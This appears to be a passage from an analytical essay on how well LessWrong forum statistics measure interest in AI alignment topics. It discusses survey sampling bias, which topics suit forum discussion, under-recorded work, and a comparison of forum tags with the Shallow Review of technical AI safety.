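How much research appears first on the forums, or only there, depends partly on a long-running argument about where alignment researchers should publish. David Krueger, a machine learning academic, argued on LessWrong that they should write for existing academic communities. He suspected that staying out of academia protects researchers' position, because people who want to work on the subject have to come to them and more experienced outsiders are less likely to prove them wrong. Some commenters on Krueger's *Publish or perish* found it more plausible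 that people judged academic publishing not worth the effort, or exaggerated the effort because academic formatting is boring.

A supporter who writes for both kinds of venue argued that publication mostly benefits other people, who can find the work and build on it, while the burden falls on the author. Authors who consider only their own interests will therefore publish too little. The same commenter thought that reviewers would quickly demolish some forum work as half-finished or as a repeat of research its authors didn't know about. Other readers complained that people on the forum ignored relevant fields and reinvented what already existed.

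A researcher who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, however, found the forum far better than a journal because comments arrive quickly and everyone can read them. Another commenter objected that getting results into a conference would at least halve the real progress on some projects. This commenter also disagreed with Krueger's supporter about incentives, arguing that academics already have strong reasons to produce papers, including ones that do little for their field, because papers bring jobs, grants and status. The commenter had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work, but was confident that blog posts and conversations had brought the ideas to more neuroscientists than journals would have. Krueger's supporter replied that few people are that good at reaching out, and that newcomers without a PhD need a record outsiders can recognise.

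Putting a post on arXiv is a possible compromise, but its moderators don't accept everything. They twice rejected a post by Neel Nanda on how a small network learns arithmetic, first as a simple PDF, giving "Blog post" as the reason, and again after he had it typeset like a paper. Other forum authors have had no trouble, usually after substantial rewriting. One estimated that a conceptual post had taken less than 20 hours to write and logged another 89 hours turning it into a paper. Much of that time went into new text, figures and citations that the author considered improvements, and some went into adjusting page margins.

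At that rate, conversion takes a few weeks of full-time work, so it can't account for most of a nine-month lead. The sparse autoencoder researchers spent those months on new experiments. The work of conversion matters more for short conceptual posts, because converting one can take several times as much work as writing it, and an author who is happy with the forum's readers has little reason to do it.

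## Whose interests the forums reflect

The forums' statistics reflect the interests of the people who write, vote and comment there, who resemble neither the public nor AI researchers in general. A researcher who publishes only at conferences, for example, adds nothing to the statistics. The best information about the forums' users comes from a survey that community members have run in most years since 2009.

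### Who answers the survey

The recent surveys are unofficial. Their organiser, who writes as Screwtape, supports meetups for readers of Scott Alexander's blog and doesn't work for LessWrong. LessWrong's list of posts about surveys shows that Screwtape opened the 2024 survey on 2 December of that year and published the results on 14 March 2025. Over 33 days, 279 people responded. Many skipped some questions, so these percentages are of the people who answered each one:

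| Question | Answers in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Country | United States 49.3%, United Kingdom 6.9%, Canada 6.6%, Germany 5.8% |
| Primary language | English 71.0% |
| Age | Median 31 |
| Sex at birth | Male 91.6% |
| Field of work or study | Practical computing 36.7%, AI 15.4%, other academic computer science 5.6% |
| Member of the AI alignment community? | Yes 23.8%, "sorta" 28.8%, no 47.3% |

Respondents used to be younger. In *2022 Survey Results*, about 56% were under 30, and the surveys from 2009 to 2014 consistently found a mean age of 27.

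More respondents considered themselves members of the alignment community (62) than worked or studied in AI (41), so some of the interest in alignment comes from people with other jobs. Almost half said they weren't members at all. More than 40% of the site's posts are about AI, but Screwtape says they tune out most of those posts. When Screwtape had a language model summarise what respondents liked least about LessWrong, "AI overload" was among the complaints. So a large share of posts about AI doesn't mean that an equally large share of readers came for AI.

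Screwtape published no figures on how often people vote. Of the 207 people who reported their karma, only 32 had more than 1,000, the level at which an ordinary vote counts double.

### Why volunteers are a weak guide to readers

Screwtape posted an open invitation to the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) on the forum and left the survey open until at least 7 January 2026. Someone who visits twice a year could easily miss the invitation. By tradition, people who comment that they took the survey get upvotes, which readers without an account can't receive.

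The number of survey respondents depends heavily on publicity. It was 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. According to *2023 Survey Results* (2024), responses came in waves because Screwtape advertised the survey in one place after another to see how many people each would bring. Screwtape attributed the drop in 2024 largely to promoting the survey less during a busy December, so the drop doesn't show that LessWrong lost half its readers that year.

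The survey also attracts unusually active users. In 2024, 41% of respondents had written at least one post, and 27% had written one that reached the front page. Screwtape didn't believe that the 27% figure applied to LessWrong's users in general. The 41% figure can't apply to all readers either. The May 2026 dataset contains 6,581 accounts that have ever posted. If 41% of readers had posted, LessWrong would have only about 16,000 readers, even if everyone who ever posted still read the site. But its mailing list alone had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

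A margin of error doesn't account for this kind of bias. The usual formula gives a margin of about 4 percentage points for the 15.4% who worked or studied in AI, but that formula is only valid for a random sample. If people in AI were twice as likely as other readers to take the survey, their true share of readers would be about 8%, and if they were half as likely, it would be about 27%.

The survey is still good enough for a rough profile. If few readers were programmers, only an extreme bias could produce a sample in which most respondents work or study in computing. A better survey could invite a random sample of registered users by email, though it would miss unregistered readers, who made up 16.5% of the 2024 respondents.

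### Topics that suit the forum

LessWrong favours long informal essays that a general reader can judge. A reader can find a flaw in an argument about how a rational agent should act and post a reply in one evening. An experiment on making image classifiers harder to fool may take months, and few readers could judge its methods. Theoretical topics such as rational agency should therefore collect more posts and comments than experimental topics such as classifier robustness, even if the two interest equal numbers of researchers.

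The counts in LessWrong's August 2026 tag index fit this expectation. The tag for the Sleeping Beauty paradox, a probability puzzle about what someone should believe on waking after a coin toss determined how many times she would be woken, has 84 posts. "AI Robustness" has 35 and "Adversarial Examples", which covers inputs designed to make a model fail, has 49. Together, these two tags cover no more posts than the Sleeping Beauty tag, although robustness is a large field in academic machine learning.

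Readers' backgrounds may also skew the statistics. A commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts* tentatively predicted that forum users reviewing papers would be poor at engaging with the details, because typical commenters don't know enough machine learning. If that is right, a careful experiment can get few comments just because few readers feel able to add anything.

Interpretability is the main exception. It is largely experimental, and its tag has 1,493 posts, compared with 590 under "Decision theory". This may be because its results are often easy to appreciate without training. Most readers can see the point of the "Love" and "Hate" steering experiment, but a small improvement on a robustness benchmark means little to someone who has never used it.

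The community also likes to coin terms. "Moloch", its name for destructive competition that none of the participants want, has 116 posts. The "Prisoner's Dilemma", which economists have used for decades to study similar situations, has 80. A memorable name is easy to search for and tag, so a topic that has one is probably easier to find in the statistics than a topic that people describe in various ordinary words.

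### Posts without citations

In the 2022 discussion under *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, the reader who had stopped reading most AI posts gave as a reason that most of them don't cite earlier work or explain how they relate to it. This matters for anyone counting the posts. When a post seemed familiar, the reader couldn't tell whether its author had something new to add, was trying to explain a known idea better, or had reinvented it without realising, and usually gave up. The reader wanted a norm that AI posts should cite what they build on and explain what is new, and expected this to lead to fewer posts of higher quality.

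One person replied that much of what they wanted to write consisted mostly of references to papers, but that formatting citations for LessWrong was a chore. They wished the site would search for related papers as they typed. Another suggested that GPT-3, then a recent language model, could find related LessWrong posts. A further proposal was a standard format for alignment posts, similar to the abstract, methods and results of a scientific paper, though this might constrain authors without improving their posts.

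The missing citations make it hard to tell progress from repetition. If a topic has 30 posts in a year and 20 of them independently arrive at the same three ideas, the count is the same as if each post had built on the previous one. The repeated posts still show attention, since 20 people thought the topic worth writing about, but the count would overstate the amount of research.

This probably inflates the counts for conceptual topics more than for experimental ones, because two people can easily think of the same objection within a week of each other but rarely happen to run the same month-long training experiment. If the proposed norm had caught on and worked as the reader hoped, the number of AI posts would also have fallen without any loss of interest.

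### Work the forums under-record

Research on fairness in AI systems, such as whether a hiring program treats applicants of different races equally, is hard to find in the tag index. "AI Ethics" has only 14 posts. "Fairness" has 43, but the tag's name doesn't limit it to AI, so many of them may be about fairness between people. Many LessWrong users probably see AI fairness as a separate field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety, which would clearly include research on the hiring program. They argue, however, that this definition is in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their work. A topic's low count on LessWrong can therefore reflect where people draw the boundary of the field rather than how much research exists.

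The separation extends beyond fairness. One long-time user in the 2022 discussion visited LessWrong almost entirely for its AI content and also read a machine learning forum on Reddit. This user described a "significant" and mostly unresolved disconnect between alignment and mainstream machine learning, but thought the trend looked promising.

The forums contain none of the research that companies keep private, and outsiders have no good way to estimate how much there is. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* used only public information and acknowledged that this put it off by an unknown factor. Companies may also be more likely to withhold results that could help competitors or attackers. If so, forum statistics would especially understate interest in those subjects, but this is conjecture.

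Policy is a more complicated case. The "AI Governance" tag has 1,132 posts, so people clearly discuss policy on LessWrong, but much of the work consists of meetings, drafts and negotiations that nobody writes up. The popular 2025 post about briefing more than 70 lawmakers counts as one post. The tag for SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024 after months of national debate, has 14 posts. Some discussion of the bill probably carries only broader tags, so 14 is a minimum.

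Much discussion also takes place on other platforms. The *Shallow review* concentrates on papers and blog posts rather than Twitter posts, GitHub code, Discord conversations, or privately shared documents. These channels seem better suited to quick reactions and unfinished plans than public forums, so a topic could be well known among researchers before anyone posts about it on a forum. Screwtape suspects that parts of the wider community now descend from LessWrong without referring to it.

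The index has a tag for posts in Russian, with 10 posts. Chinese isn't among the nine primary languages that Screwtape lists separately in the 2024 results. LessWrong therefore probably misses nearly all discussion of alignment in Chinese, though these figures don't measure how much there is. A post's language is also a poor guide to its author's nationality, because 29% of respondents use an English-language site even though English isn't their primary language.

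### How outsiders describe the community

Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They argue that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.

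Ahmed and colleagues examine four places where the community develops its ideas: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, and chooses a career in AI safety because of them. The student then builds language models at a tech company while reading safety papers posted on the forums. People like this student carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. The article also stresses the role of funding, especially the grants that FTX's Future Fund made in 2022.

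LessWrong's tags support part of this description. "AI Alignment Fieldbuilding", which covers efforts to recruit and support people in the field, has 591 posts, and "AI Timelines", about when advanced AI will arrive, has 552, compared with 444 for "AI Evaluations". Prizes produced fewer posts. A count of AI posts therefore includes many about recruitment and forecasting as well as research. The tags can't show whether these activities sustain one another as closely as Ahmed and colleagues believe, and how people came to a belief doesn't settle whether it is true.

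The article got little response on LessWrong, where someone who hadn't written it posted the abstract and introduction. One reader found the introduction hard to get through and couldn't identify its main point. The other comments were about formatting and who had written the article. Nobody defended or disputed the article's claims about the community.

Ahmed was more critical in a podcast interview. According to the programme's summary of *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she sees the community as sustained by an urgency that it keeps reproducing, and as rooted largely in American hostility towards China. The forum's statistics provide little evidence for the second claim, since the tag "China" has 98 posts, some of which may not be about AI. But the low count doesn't refute her, because fear of a Chinese lead could influence what people work on without being the subject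 of their posts.

Other writers have taken up the article's account. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of machines escaping human control to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and says the culture that Ahmed and colleagues describe drives much of today's research and policymaking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

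The EA Forum post *Against EA community received wisdom* criticises the use of comments and upvotes in place of peer review. It argues that many communities have tried to design good institutions for finding the truth, that nearly every academic discipline settled on peer review, and that governments rely on it whenever they can. The post's readers are probably no better at designing institutions than those communities, which have also been doing it for longer.

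However, academic reviewers have their own preferences. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* points out that some alignment research, including *Risks from Learned Optimization*, is hard to place at machine learning conferences. Reviews from a large conference would probably be useful, but they would not focus on alignment the way most alignment researchers would. Measuring interest only through peer-reviewed papers would avoid many of LessWrong's biases but introduce those of conference reviewers.

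### Comparison with a list of current research

Comparing the forums' tags with a list of research compiled for a different purpose can also show what the forums emphasise. The yearly *Shallow review* divides technical AI safety into research agendas and lists papers and researchers for each. For the 2025 edition, the reviewers went through every arXiv paper on alignment, all Alignment Forum posts and a year of Twitter. They warned that they weren't specialists in most of the subjects and had spent only about two hours on each entry.

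The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* page (2025) has agendas for different kinds of evaluation, or tests of what models can do and how they behave. Five of these agendas list 69 papers: 34 on capabilities, 13 on autonomy, 11 on situational awareness (what models understand about themselves and their circumstances), 6 on weapons of mass destruction, and 5 on measuring progress towards human-level AI. The review's *Pragmatic interpretability* page (2025) covers the use of fairly simple interpretability tools on practical safety problems and lists ten people.

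| Topic | LessWrong posts, all years | In the 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 444 | 69 papers in five agendas |
| Situational awareness | 63 | 11 papers |
| Interpretability | 1,493 | 10 researchers named under pragmatic interpretability |

The absolute numbers aren't comparable, because the tags go back many years and the review is about recent work. It makes more sense to compare a topic's relative size in the two sources:

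representation ratio = topic's share of forum posts / topic's share of listed papers

If every post about situational awareness also has the evaluations tag, the topic makes up 63 of 444 evaluation posts (14.2%). It makes up 11 of the 69 papers (15.9%), so the ratio of its forum share to its paper share is 0.89. A ratio of 1 would mean the topic is equally prominent in both, and 0.89 is close enough to count as agreement. With so few papers, the margin of error on the 15.9% is about 9 percentage points either way.

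Even this agreement could be partly accidental. Some posts may have the "Situational Awareness" tag because they discuss *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay series about the race to build advanced AI. The LessWrong tag for evaluations also covers more than the review's five agendas. To get a reliable ratio, an analyst would have to sort the forum posts from 2025 by the review's definitions.

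Both sources treat interpretability as an important topic. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) makes its main division between "black-box" research, which studies a model from the outside, and "white-box" research, which looks inside it. The entry's list of ten people can't be used to tell how many work full-time on interpretability, because it is introduced only as "some names" and is so mixed. It includes people who write on the forums, such as Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, but also the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

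Differences in categories can create an apparent gap in interest, as with steering. LessWrong's "Activation Engineering" tag, which covers steering, has 102 posts. The review has an entry for steering but also mentions it as a tool of pragmatic interpretability. Papers on steering could reasonably go under either entry, so comparing the tag with only one of them could make LessWrong seem more interested in steering than researchers are.

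Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) also lists assumptions that could justify work on steering, including that models contain no mesa-optimizers and that deceiving people without practice is hard for a model. LessWrong has 163 posts under "Mesa-Optimization" and 384 under "Deceptive Alignment", so forum users have written much more about the problems this approach assumes away than about steering itself. Those posts may have persuaded some researchers to avoid steering, but they may also be numerous because anyone can join the argument.

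The review is a useful check on the forum statistics because its bias is partly the opposite of theirs. It tried to include early-stage ideas that are hard to explain, but admits that it mostly captured work that could already be a paper. The forums have plenty of these early-stage ideas. If a topic is prominent in both sources, a preference for essays or papers is unlikely to be the whole reason.

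But the review isn't independent of the forums. The reviewers belong to the same community, publish the review on LessWrong and used the Alignment Forum as one of their main sources. Their arXiv search for the word "alignment" returned papers on sequence alignment, which they had to remove, and would miss a paper on robustness or fairness that never uses the word. They also deliberately left out policy, misuse and several other subjects. A topic may therefore be missing from both the review and the forums because the same community overlooked it.

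Surveys of researchers can have this problem too. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports how promising alignment researchers found the research directions listed in an earlier edition of the review. The researchers predicted one another's views well, but didn't think that current research covered the full range of plausible approaches. If they are right, even a perfect count of current work would leave out some promising ideas because nobody is working on them yet.

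Silva's classification of conference papers draws on conference programmes instead of the community's own lists. It includes only about 8 papers on agent foundations from 2025, while the LessWrong tag has 345 posts from all years. The gap is partly due to comparing one year with many, and partly because conferences have little room for research without experiments. The conference figure probably understates interest among alignment researchers, and the forum's count would be a very poor guide to interest among machine learning researchers in general.
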